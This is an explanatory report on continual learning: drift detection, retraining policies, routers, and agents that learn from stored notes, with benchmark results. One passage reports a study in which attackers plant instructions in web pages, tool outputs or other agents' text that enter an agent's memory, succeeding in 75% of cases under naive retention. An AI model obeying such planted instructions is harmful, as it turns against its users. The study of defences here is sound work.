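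Cursor ran a related experiment on a smaller model from the Qwen family. It continued pre-training on code using three amounts of compute, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that had become better at predicting code scored higher after reinforcement learning. This supports training on more code, but not the claim that other knowledge interfered. According to Cassano, the continued pre-training also included web data and general knowledge.

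The explanation of the price is also incomplete. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, as many as Kimi, the model it started from. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 32 billion, or about 3%. Knowledge of poetry therefore takes up memory but may add little to the arithmetic needed to write code. A more plausible explanation is that specialisation raised Kimi's accuracy in Cursor's product to a level that otherwise required a more expensive model. Cursor believes that Composer 2 is probably smaller than rival models of similar ability.

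Later results fit this more modest version of the argument. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that on several independent tests of coding the next version, Composer 2.5, ranked below both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in third place. It led on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. With more effort allowed, general models overtook it there too, as a table that Cursor published in July 2026 shows:

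| Model and effort setting | CursorBench 3.1 (%) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum | 72.9 | $18.02 |
| Claude Fable 5, medium | 69.8 | $8.27 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3 | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | $0.55 |

GPT-5.5 scored about one point more than Composer 2.5 and cost eight times as much. Customers have to weigh these costs, but they are only a rough guide to the computing involved because they partly reflect what each company chooses to charge. If the score is the share of tasks solved, then for every hundred tasks, Fable 5 at medium effort would fail on about 6.6 fewer than Composer 2.5 and cost $772 more, or about $117 for each failure avoided. The general model is worth that price if a failed attempt wastes a day, but the specialist is the better buy if it wastes a few minutes.

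### Routers and cases that fit no specialist

An operator with several specialised models needs a router to choose which one handles each case. When each case carries a reliable label, such as the make of a drive, the router can simply look up the matching model. Otherwise it has to infer the scenario from the input, and an ordinary router that does this can only choose from a predefined list of scenarios.

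Suppose the disk operator's records lack the make, and a router infers it from temperature. Drives of make A run at about 30°C and drives of make B at about 40°C, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees for both, and the two makes are equally common. For a drive at temperature x, the odds in favour of B are

e^((10/9)(x − 35))

At 40°C the odds are about 260 to 1 in favour of B, so the router correctly chooses B. Then a drive of a third make arrives, running at 60°C, and the formula gives odds of about a trillion to one in favour of B. These odds are far higher than for a typical B drive because the formula compares how well the known makes fit without checking whether either fits well. A separate check on the distance from B's average would have raised an alarm, since 60°C is nearly seven standard deviations away.

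A classifier that chooses among known faults will also label a new fault as one of them. *MouldIt* (2026), which studies the moulding of plastic parts, lists several attempts to deal with this. One diagnoses unseen faults from their attributes, so it can represent a new fault as a new combination of familiar attributes.

Averaging the specialists' answers removes the need to choose one specialist, but unsuitable specialists can still make the combined answer worse. If one specialist gives the correct fault a probability of 0.9 and two unsuitable ones give it 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4. If none of them has learned the case, averaging may only combine three poor guesses.

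A better arrangement sends cases that fit no specialist to a broad model or a person. In the earlier example, suppose that 10% of cases are unfamiliar and that a router sends those it classes as familiar to the specialist and the rest to the broad model. The router catches 70% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly diverts 10% of the familiar ones. If each model keeps its usual accuracy on the cases it receives, even this mediocre router helps: the combination is right 95.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the specialist alone and 93.5% for the broad model alone. But if errors on unfamiliar cases do ten times as much harm as errors on familiar ones, the router has to catch just over 90% of the unfamiliar cases before the combination does better than the broad model alone.

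Passing doubtful cases to a person can remove a large share of the errors. Butt, Romanelli and Roche (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, tested a system that gives no answer when its estimated uncertainty is too high. Declining 9% of decisions reduced risk by up to 63%, whereas declining the same share at random would have removed only about 9% of the errors. However, the tests used synthetic data, and 63% was the best result.

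Such a check fails when an unfamiliar case looks exactly like a familiar one. This can happen with the drive software that counts harmless retries as errors, because the error count alone does not show which software a drive has. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) states that, in general, if the correct answer depends on the domain and the input does not reveal the domain, no fixed model can be accurate on every domain. This applies both to a broad model and to a set of specialists. The operator could supply the software version or, if it is not on record, recent examples from the same drives with known outcomes.

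## Detecting that conditions have changed and deciding when to update

A deployed model keeps giving answers after conditions change, often with no outward sign that they have become less reliable. An operator can detect the change by monitoring the model's inputs or its errors.

### Changes in inputs and changes in errors

Inputs are easy to monitor because they are available immediately. A common method, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the distribution of a reading in two periods. For each possible value, it calculates the share of readings below that value in each period, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of drives ran below 35°C last quarter and 52% do now, the gap at 35°C is 8 points. The test raises an alarm if the largest gap is one that chance alone would rarely produce.

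With a lot of data, this test detects even trivial gaps. Given 100,000 independent readings in each period, a gap of about 0.6 points is significant at the usual 5% level. Many of these changes do no harm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined a dataset of 590,000 transactions used for fraud detection. Of its 428 input features, 190 had clearly shifted between the first half and the second, yet the model's accuracy did not consistently fall.

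An input monitor can also miss a harmful change. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model at the telecoms company Ericsson that predicts whether a router network will become congested in the next hour. Equipment upgrades changed how packet delay and stability related to congestion, but the distribution of the inputs stayed the same.

Monitoring errors can catch this kind of change, but it requires labels (the correct answers for past cases), which may arrive late. The disk model estimates whether a drive will fail within thirty days, so nobody can label a drive healthy until thirty days have passed. Failures can be labeled as soon as they happen, so the earliest labels contain too many of them. If technicians replace a drive because of a warning, they may never learn whether it would have failed.

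### The Page-Hinkley test

The Page-Hinkley test, which grew out of a 1954 paper by Page, detects a rise in an average. To monitor a model's errors, it works as follows:

1. Record xₜ = 1 if the model was wrong on case t, and xₜ = 0 if it was right.
2. Subtract a reference error rate r and an allowance δ, and add the result to a running sum: mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − r − δ), starting from m₀ = 0.
3. Keep the lowest value that the sum has reached so far, Mₜ.
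4. Raise an alarm when mₜ − Mₜ > λ, where λ is a threshold chosen in advance.

The allowance prevents alarms over small rises in the error rate. While the rate is below r + δ, the sum tends to fall and its minimum falls with it.

Suppose the reference error rate is fixed at 5%, the allowance is 5 points and the threshold is 10. Each correct answer then lowers the sum by 0.1, and each error raises it by 0.9. At the normal error rate, the sum changes by an average of (5 × 0.9) − (95 × 0.1) = −5 per hundred cases. If errors rise to 20%, the average change is (20 × 0.9) − (80 × 0.1) = +10, so the alarm comes after about 100 cases on average. Twelve errors in a row would trigger it sooner, but one error alone would not.

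A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *PageHinkley* in CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, defaults to an allowance of half a percentage point and a threshold of 50. With these settings and the reference still at 5%, detecting the same rise would take about 345 cases. In the common version of the test, described in *NOMAD* (2025), the reference is the running average of all observations so far. New errors gradually raise that average, which can delay the alarm further.

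Successive cases also need to be roughly independent. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) reports that applying the test to every reading in a correlated stream produced about ten times too many alarms. Averaging the readings in blocks of 100 reduced the problem. Daily predictions for a single drive are also correlated, since a prediction that is wrong on Monday will probably be wrong again on Tuesday.

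### Rare faults hidden in the overall error rate

The test can miss a serious failure on rare cases. Suppose faults make up 1% of cases and the model's recall, the share of real faults that it flags, falls from 80% to 30%. Missed faults rise from 0.2% of all cases to 0.7%, which raises the overall error rate only from 5% to 5.5%. With the settings above, the sum still falls by 4.5 per hundred cases, so the alarm almost never sounds.

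A smaller allowance is not much better. CapyMOA's default of half a point equals the rise, so the sum would stop falling but would not tend to climb.

The solution is to run a separate monitor for each class. A monitor for faults tracks errors only on real faults, where the error rate has jumped from 20% to 70%. With a reference of 20% and the same allowance and threshold as before, each fault adds 0.45 to the sum on average, so the alarm goes off after about 22 faults. But when faults are 1% of cases, 22 faults take about 2,200 cases to appear, and their labels may take even longer to arrive.

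Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, give an example where recall on defective products falls from 75% to 25% but overall error stays the same, because false alarms fall by as much as missed defects rise. Their method monitors four rates, giving more weight to recent cases: the share of real positives the model gets right (recall), the share of real negatives it gets right, and the shares of its positive and negative predictions that are correct. Monitoring recall alone would miss changes that affect only the other three.

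Monitoring inputs can still miss drift when the data are imbalanced. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (2026) points out that large groups of cases can mask a substantial change in a small one. In the experiments of *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022), detectors based on the data distribution found no drift when the two classes were imbalanced.

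Better monitoring is of limited use if the model learns rare cases poorly. In one comparison in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017), methods that only corrected for class imbalance had better recall after a change than methods that also used a drift detector. The rare class in that comparison made up about a tenth of the data, so the result may not hold for much rarer classes.

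### Fixed schedules, alarms and continual updates

An operator can retrain on a fixed schedule, retrain after an alarm, or update the model as each case arrives. In *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches on data-centre records covering 36 months of disk data from Backblaze, 28 days of computing jobs from Google and eight weeks of jobs from Alibaba.

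The disk models used a week of readings to predict whether a drive would develop sector errors in the following week. Lyu and colleagues trained each model on the first 18 months of data, then tested it on each later month. Whenever they retrained a model, they used the latest 18 months. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen failing drive above a randomly chosen healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

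The table shows results for a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and a small neural network. All three alarms used labelled data. DDM responds when the error rate rises well above its lowest level, and STEPD when recent accuracy falls significantly below earlier accuracy. PERM tests whether shuffling the data from two periods changes a model's error.

| When to retrain | Random forest: AUC | Retrainings | Neural network: AUC | Retrainings |
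|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.86 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Every month | 0.90 | 17 | 0.90 | 17 |
| DDM alarm | 0.90 | 3 | 0.90 | 4 |
| STEPD alarm | 0.90 | 11 | 0.90 | 10 |
| PERM alarm | 0.86 | 1 | 0.90 | 7 |

The DDM alarm matched monthly retraining with about a fifth of the work. PERM was less dependable. It trained 100 extra models for each check, so it used more training time than monthly retraining for four of the five kinds of model.

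Retraining less often saves little on computing and more on the work of testing and releasing each new model. The paper's computing costs are too high because it multiplies an hourly price of $0.504 by a time in seconds. Its average of $6,746 for monthly retraining on the disk data should be about $1.87.

Methods that update a model as data arrive gave mixed results. On the Backblaze disk data, three of them scored between 0.87 and 0.91, and the best narrowly beat every other approach. On the Google data they scored between 0.68 and 0.89, while a random forest retrained daily reached 0.97. They also did poorly on the Alibaba data. Lyu and colleagues suggest that failure rates changed gradually in the disk data but erratically in the other two datasets. The best method on the disk data took about 63,000 seconds to make its predictions, compared with 240 for the random forest retrained monthly,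 though part of that gap may come from less efficient software.

In 4 of the 17 months, the retrained random forest disk model did significantly worse the next month than it would have without the update, and in two others the update made no significant difference. Lyu and colleagues also tested a hypothetical policy that used hindsight to retrain only when doing so would improve the next month's results. It beat monthly retraining for the random forest but not for the neural network, because an update that hurts next month can still help later.

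### Alarms that need few labels or none

*McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended to detect a loss of accuracy without labels. It applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test only to the inputs that matter most to the model, about 7 of 19 for the disk model, to ignore changes that have little effect on predictions.

They tested McUDI on a year of the Backblaze data, split into weeks, and on the Google jobs, split into days. They counted a period as changed if the model's overall error rate differed significantly from that of the previous period.

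| Data and monitor | Changed periods flagged (%) | Stable periods left alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Disks, all inputs | 72 | 9 |
| Disks, McUDI | 69 | 44 |
| Jobs, all inputs | 90 | 0 |
| Jobs, McUDI | 82 | 1 |

The two percentages would add up to about 100 for an alarm that went off at random. Only McUDI on the disk data did better. In the retraining test, McUDI still triggered an average of 23.4 of the 25 possible updates to the disk model. The model's AUC was 0.91, the same as with weekly retraining, compared with 0.90 without any retraining. McUDI reduced the number of labels needed for retraining by only 6% for disks (about 260,000 labels) and 9% for jobs (about 30,000).

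CDSeer, a method from Pham and colleagues, still uses a small number of labels, which lets it detect changes like the one at Ericsson. It groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters, and an expert labels one case from each. CDSeer spreads those labels to similar cases and uses them to train a second model, the inspector. A Page-Hinkley test then monitors how often the deployed model's predictions differ from the inspector's.

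The Ericsson data contained two known changes. The ordinary Page-Hinkley test, with labels for every case, found one of them and gave no false alarms. CDSeer found both with labels for 0.6% of cases, and 71% of its alarms were correct. Retraining after CDSeer's alarms raised accuracy only from 96.56% to 96.76%, and a model that never predicted congestion would have scored about 96%. At a labelling rate of 0.6%, an expert labels about six cases in every thousand, so if only ten of the thousand are faults, the expert may not see any of them.

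### Later comparisons

Dasari's 2026 study is less favourable to alarms. It tested a simple linear model in 3,933 runs with changes in simulated data, network-intrusion records and loan records. The model could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and each retraining took effect after a delay. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on the simulated data after the change.

| When to retrain | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
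|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error rate above a fixed threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Statistical alarm (ADWIN) | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The threshold alarm used up most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change, and ADWIN often missed gradual changes. In the 2023 study, the alarms used about a million disk records a month, so chance had little effect on the error rate, and retraining was unlimited. Alarms therefore seem most useful when each check uses many labels. Under Dasari's limit, unused retrainings also didn't count in a method's favor, although avoiding retraining is the main benefit of an alarm.

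Updating after every case worked better than any of these policies on the simulated data, with an average accuracy of about 77%. Adding full retraining made no practical difference. However, Dasari used a linear model and assumed that every label arrived immediately. The main measure was accuracy after the change, so the study does not show how much a model would forget about the earlier conditions. Updating a neural network after every case also risks the temporary drops described earlier.

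*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious policy, which retrains the model only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions is not met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model.

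They compared the cautious policy with six others on 13 data streams. When retraining costs were low, frequent retraining worked best. When costs were higher, the cautious policy beat a fixed schedule, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining on four streams, but only within a limited range of costs. It made far fewer updates before a real change had begun, but on most of the partly simulated streams it balanced accuracy and cost less well overall than retraining after every alarm.

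The choice of detector may matter less than how the system responds when it detects a change. In the interference study, replacing the main detector with a Page-Hinkley test made no statistically distinguishable difference when the system kept and reorganised its older data.

### Broken sensors, seasons and outliers

A broken sensor can look like a new scenario, and retraining on its readings would teach the model something false. Sadeghian and colleagues check the inputs for missing values, readings that have stopped changing, and averages or variances more than three standard deviations from normal. These checks need no labels, so they work without delay. Some healthy inputs stay constant for long periods, so the time each one may go unchanged before it is flagged depends on its longest constant run in clean data. The system also measures the typical jump between successive readings, because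 a fault that scrambles their order may make the jumps much larger while the average and spread still look normal.

These checks cannot always separate a fault from a real change. A new make of drive that runs at 60°C would fail the three-deviation check just as a broken thermometer would. The operator needs other evidence, such as purchase records or a second thermometer. If the odd readings come from every make of drive in one rack, the rack's cooling or its sensors are more likely causes than a new make.

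Even correct detection does not guarantee a better result. On a test stream with corrupted inputs, Sadeghian and colleagues found that their policy cancelled updates but still did worse than policies that kept retraining.

To recognize a seasonal change, the operator needs to compare current data with data from the same season in earlier years. If drives run hotter every summer, the operator can bring back a stored summer model or adapter instead of training a new one. Retraining after each switch may produce a model suited to conditions that are about to end. All of Dasari's retraining policies did poorly on recurring changes. The threshold alarm did best, but its lead could be due to chance. Lyu and colleagues looked for seasons in the disk data by measuring how closely failure rates followed those of earlier periods. They found links only over one or two months, but three years of records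 are too few to show much about a yearly pattern.

A single strange case is weak evidence that conditions have changed, so operators usually wait for more. When faults are rare, though, that case may be the first example of a new kind of failure. The operator should keep the record and have someone inspect the drive, even if one case is too little to justify retraining.

### When to leave the model alone

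An update may not be worthwhile even if the change is real. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) notes that common detectors do not show how much new data a model needs before retraining is reliable. Waiting for that data leaves less time for the update to help. With the default settings in Sadeghian and colleagues' system, labels arrive 800 cases late and retraining needs 1,890 labelled cases, so retraining cannot start until about 2,690 cases after the change.

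If every error costs the same, an update is worth making when

g × (N − d) > C

where g is the expected gain in accuracy, N is the number of cases before conditions change again, d is the number that pass before the update takes effect, and C is the cost of the update, measured in errors. Suppose an update would raise accuracy by 2 points and conditions will last for 10,000 cases. If it could take effect at once, it would prevent 200 errors. After a delay of 2,690 cases, it would prevent only about 146. An update that costs as much as 170 errors would be worth making in the first situation but not in the second.

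For rare faults, the operator should assess the harm from missed faults and false alarms separately. An update that gives fewer warnings could raise overall accuracy by 2 points but still do harm if it misses more failing drives.

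## Learning through context and stored notes, with the weights unchanged

A language model can use new information without waiting for retraining, because its answers depend on the text in its context as well as on its weights. Leaving random variation aside,

answer = f(θ, c, x)

where θ stands for the weights, c for the context and x for the question. A developer can change the answer by changing c and leaving θ alone, which researchers call in-context learning. A correction to one answer can then improve the next.

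### One cycle of learning from experience

Suppose an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, answers questions about an online shop's database. The software around the model, known as the harness, supplies its context and carries out its actions. One cycle of learning goes as follows:

1. The agent receives a question about the price of a camera. It searches the tables, finds a price column and answers $49,900.
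2. An automatic check reports that the answer is wrong. The agent looks again and finds that the electronics table gives prices in cents.
3. The harness stores the experience. It can keep the full record of the attempt or have the model condense it into a note, such as "electronics prices are in cents".
4. When the next question arrives, the harness selects what to put in the context. It can include everything or only the records most similar to the new question. To measure similarity, it usually converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists.
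5. The model reads the selected text along with the question. If the note is there, it can divide by 100 without having to rediscover the rule.
6. The harness stores the new attempt and may correct or delete the old note.

The weights don't change, and a company can keep separate notes for each customer. But the model's behaviour can still change. A wrong or outdated note can spoil an answer the model would have got right by itself, and a search of the notes can miss the right one.

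### Limited space and harmful notes

Keeping the full history in context soon takes a lot of computation. If each task adds 2,000 tokens, the model must process 198,000 tokens of history before it starts the hundredth task, and 9.9 million over all 100 tasks. Retrieving ten 200-token notes for each task would reduce the total to 200,000, but a person or a program has to decide which notes to write and retrieve.

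The problem is sharper on phones and robots, which have little memory. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, gave every stored entry a score and discarded the lowest:

score = (V − λH) / b

Here V is the entry's expected usefulness, H its expected harm, λ the weight given to harm, and b the entry's size in bytes. H is higher for entries that are very specific to an unusual past case or come from a doubtful source. This rule cut the store from 287 to 107 kilobytes and kept 97% of the full store's accuracy.

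The source of an entry matters because an agent may store text from web pages, tool outputs or other agents, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of these. When the system kept every entry and favoured recent ones, 75% of the planted attacks succeeded, compared with none when it used the full score. A filter based only on usefulness still let attacks through, because attackers write entries that look useful.

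### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests how much agents improve as they work through a series of related problems. It covers six domains: fixing bugs in two software projects, mapping radio signals, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each series has 12 to 120 problems and some hidden regularity that a model can't know from its training, such as a poker opponent who never folds.

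To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every problem. The gain on problem t is

gₜ = (reward with experience)ₜ − (reward without experience)ₜ

where the reward is the score on that problem. The domains use different scoring scales, so the overall results use a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

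In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews, using a database with cryptic column names and inconsistent units. A correct answer scores 1 − q/15, where q is the number of exploratory queries the agent ran first, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that has learned the layout needs fewer queries. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.5513 with experience and 0.2050 without it when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its normalised gain was (0.5513 − 0.2050) / (1 − 0.2050), or 43.6%.

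After question 20, a database migration makes some of this experience obsolete. One table is renamed, so queries that use the old name fail and reveal the change. But the old column of electronics prices remains alongside a new column with updated prices, so an agent that follows its earlier notes gets a plausible but outdated price. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often repeated early mistakes even after being told their answers were wrong.

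They compared several ways of storing experience:

- Full history keeps the entire conversation until the context is full.
- A notepad holds notes that the model writes and revises itself.
- Mem0 extracts notes automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step.
- ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each problem.
- Claude Code keeps one long conversation and condenses it as it grows.

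The table shows normalised gains for two models. The cost is for one run through all six domains.

| Model | Storage | Gain, all domains (%) | Gain, database (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 | 24.2 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 | 36.2 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 | 6.9 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 | 18.7 | $14 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 | 25.3 | $30 |
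| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 | 43.6 | $39 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 | 11.2 | $32 |

Full history with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall gain, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support that conclusion for the notepad and ACE with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched full history overall and beat it on the database. Full history had a higher reward than Mem0 (20.1% versus 15.1%), but the margins of error overlap.

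Full history probably works well because it keeps the exact queries and results, while a note discards details before anyone knows which ones later problems will need. A model writing notes can also turn a few observations into a misleading rule. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard bet in the game) with no memory and 340 with full history, but only 115 with its own notes.

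The series was short, which also favoured keeping the full history. An agent deployed for months would eventually run out of context and have to condense or discard some of that history.

Even relevant experience did not always help. In the survival task, an agent gave identical estimates for 28 of 36 patient groups because the current study lacked the variables that defined them. The agent had seen related data in earlier studies but did not use that data. In the sales task, an agent forecast flat sales of about 230 beds a year. After one more round of feedback, it forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over five years.

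### Results from newer models

The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still lists only the original 12 systems, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), released in October, tested some later models. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. In one task, the agent works for a team that maintains an old processor design. It identifies relevant bug fixes, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, reviews the design's security and documents the remaining defects for customers.

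The exam tested 17 combinations of model and harness, all with fixed weights. In one trial, agents could submit their work once per level. In a separate trial, an agent that failed received feedback on the general type of error and could revise its work once. Feedback and revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, improved from 42.2% to 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

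The 47.7% includes levels the agent never reached, which count as failures. The agent reached 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286, or 76% of those it attempted. A language model graded the work, and its grades matched those of human graders on 96.9% of individual checklist items. But an agent must satisfy every item to pass a level, and each level has about 27, so even rare grading errors could change a fair number of results.

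The median gain of 5.3 points combines the effect of feedback with that of a second attempt at the same level, so it does not measure knowledge carried from one task to another. The paper acknowledges that measuring retained knowledge would require a comparison with agents whose memory is reset before each task.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* makes a more direct comparison. Agents play a little-known board game ten times, taking notes as they go, and their score is the better of their last two playthroughs. Epoch AI then subtracts the same model's score when it plays only twice. In July 2026 the difference was negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more of the game's 21 objectives after the longer practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models were completing two to three more.

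An outside audit in July found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI has since seen better notes from more capable models, so the improvement probably comes at least partly from better note-taking. Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs instead of ten, but the extra practice did not help much.

### Comparing stored experience with changes to the weights

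Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego tested context and weight updates under the same conditions in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026). They used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks from four environments: bugs in one software project, file management through apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries for one database.

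The agent made 16 attempts at each task in a round. Only the first round counted towards the result, and the agent could not learn from a task until that round was over. Any improvement therefore had to come from earlier tasks. The researchers repeated the experiment with five task orders in each environment.

For learning through context, the harness replayed records of past attempts without condensing them. For reinforcement learning, the researchers compared attempts' scores within each round and trained an adapter to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded under whichever rule for selecting past cases had the best average.

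| Method | Bug fixing | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone accounted for most of the improvement. Adding reinforcement learning raised the average by another 2.2 points, a small gain given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, and success on the app tasks fell. But the average rose under all four rules for selecting past cases, by between 1.1 and 6.3 points, so reinforcement learning probably helps.

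Other weight updates did not help as reliably. Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained the model to imitate a version of itself that had seen a successful attempt or the feedback. Without past cases in the context, this method lowered the average to 27.1%.

The best selection rule kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding cases once the allotted space was full. On the app tasks, rules that also admitted failed attempts reduced success from about 78% to between 63% and 67%. But in bug fixing, they did slightly better than rules that kept only successes, so the best choice of cases depends on the type of task.

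### Why agents with past cases skip checks

Past cases made the agents faster. They searched the code less often and almost stopped looking up app documentation. This saves effort when the information is the same for every task, such as the location of a file or the correct way to call an app.

The agents also skipped checks that depended on the current task. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a repaired query without first running any query. In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. One attempt with past cases correctly read the bill and found the three roommates, but requested $31.25 from each instead of $29.75 and submitted without checking. An attempt that combined past cases with reinforcement learning calculated the right share and checked all three requests before submitting. On this task, 10 of 16 attempts succeeded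 with past cases alone, and all 16 succeeded with the combination.

A record of a successful attempt shows steps that worked on an earlier task, but a shortcut that was safe there may fail on the next one. Reinforcement learning scores the result of the current task, so it can discourage shortcuts that lead to errors. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, agents went back to running test queries more often but still looked up general information less often.

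This explanation is tentative because Mirtaheri and colleagues did not establish that the extra checks caused the higher success rate. Establishing that would require an experiment that forced or prevented the checks.

The study also covers only one fairly small model and a limited set of tasks. A larger model might use its context better or check its work more consistently. Few deployed agents get 16 automatically graded attempts at the same task. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on supplied answers, but the main experiment did not measure general ability outside the four environments.

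### Forgetting without any change to the weights

Later notes can undo the benefit of earlier ones. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving agents with frozen weights the same test task repeatedly while their stores of experience grew. An agent did the test task once with an empty store and again after five other tasks that the researchers expected to help. It then worked through 100 more tasks, repeating the test after every 6 to 12 of them. The test attempts never entered the store.

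Yang and colleagues predicted which tasks would help by putting one solved task in a model's context and checking whether the model's score on another task rose or fell. They used the result if at least two of three models agreed.

Let p be the score after the five helpful tasks and pᵢ the score on a later test. Forgetting is then the average of

max(0, p − pᵢ)

over all the later tests. On programming tasks, an agent that simply retrieved similar past records showed 11.5 points of forgetting when 70% of the later tasks were of the helpful kind. When 70% were of the kind that interferes, forgetting was 18.1 points.

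This measure counts falls but not rises, so random variation inflates it. Subtracting the average rise, which Yang and colleagues report separately, leaves net losses of 5.3 and 14.9 points. The larger loss, which occurred with mostly interfering tasks, cancelled about three-quarters of a 20-point gain from the five helpful tasks. The cause is probably retrieval, because newer records that look similar to the test task can replace more useful old ones in the context.

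Memory did not always raise average scores either. On programming tasks, four of the eight memory systems scored lower on average than the same model without memory, whichever kind of history they had. AutoSkill, which stores reusable procedures, scored highest on programming but fell below the model without memory on tool-use tasks. Yang and colleagues then added a filter designed to admit only helpful experience, in full or condensed form. The filter reduced forgetting in every setting they tested.

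Developers can also test a change to the harness before adopting it, as they would test new weights. In *Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the harness includes prompts, stored experience, skills and the rules for choosing among them. After an attempt, the model proposes a revised harness. The system adopts the proposal only if it improves results on current tasks, obeys the task's rules and fails no more than a set number of old cases that the existing harness solves. The model cannot see these old cases when it acts or writes proposals.

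Kang and colleagues tested this on six kinds of simulated household task, again with Qwen3.5-9B. When they set no limit on failures among the old cases, final success averaged 63.0%, but forgetting averaged 10.9 points. When they allowed no such failures, success was 61.7% and forgetting was 2.6 points. A harness that never changed scored 47.1%.

Some forgetting remained even under the strict limit because the old cases were only a sample of what the agent could do. Another method, MemRL, also limited forgetting. It uses the results of past attempts to learn which memories are useful, and it reached 60.7% with 1.8 points of forgetting. With only 134 test episodes across the six kinds of task, the differences between MemRL and the strict version could easily be due to chance.

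## Updating the weights while protecting old behaviour

When developers change a model's weights, they can protect old behaviour in three main ways. They can train on old examples along with new ones, penalise changes that would disturb old answers, or confine the update to a small part of the model.

The earlier two-weight model makes these methods easy to compare. Training on scenario B alone moved its weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and halved the prediction on A, although weights of (0, 1) would have given correct predictions for both scenarios.

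### Replay

With replay, if a share p of the training examples is old, the model minimises

L = (1 − p) × L(new) + p × L(old)

In the two-weight model, training with any share p between 0 and 1 eventually reaches (0, 1), because both losses are zero there. The share affects only how quickly training gets there. A larger model often cannot fit everything perfectly, and the share then also affects where training ends. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that replay moves the point where a language model's training converges towards one that keeps the old facts.

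Storage needs depend on the type of data. A disk operator could keep 100,000 records of 30 readings each in about 12 megabytes, whereas high-frequency sensor data or years of customer documents take far more. Replay also adds training time. If old examples make up a share p of the training data, the model needs 1 / (1 − p) times as much training to see the same amount of new data, which is a third more at 25% and twice as much at 50%.

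Reservoir sampling is a simple way to choose which examples to store. Once a store of m examples is full, the program keeps the nth example it sees with probability m/n, replacing a randomly chosen stored one. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the store. But if one drive record in a thousand precedes a failure, a store of 10,000 records will contain only about ten such cases, so models of rare faults need a different rule.

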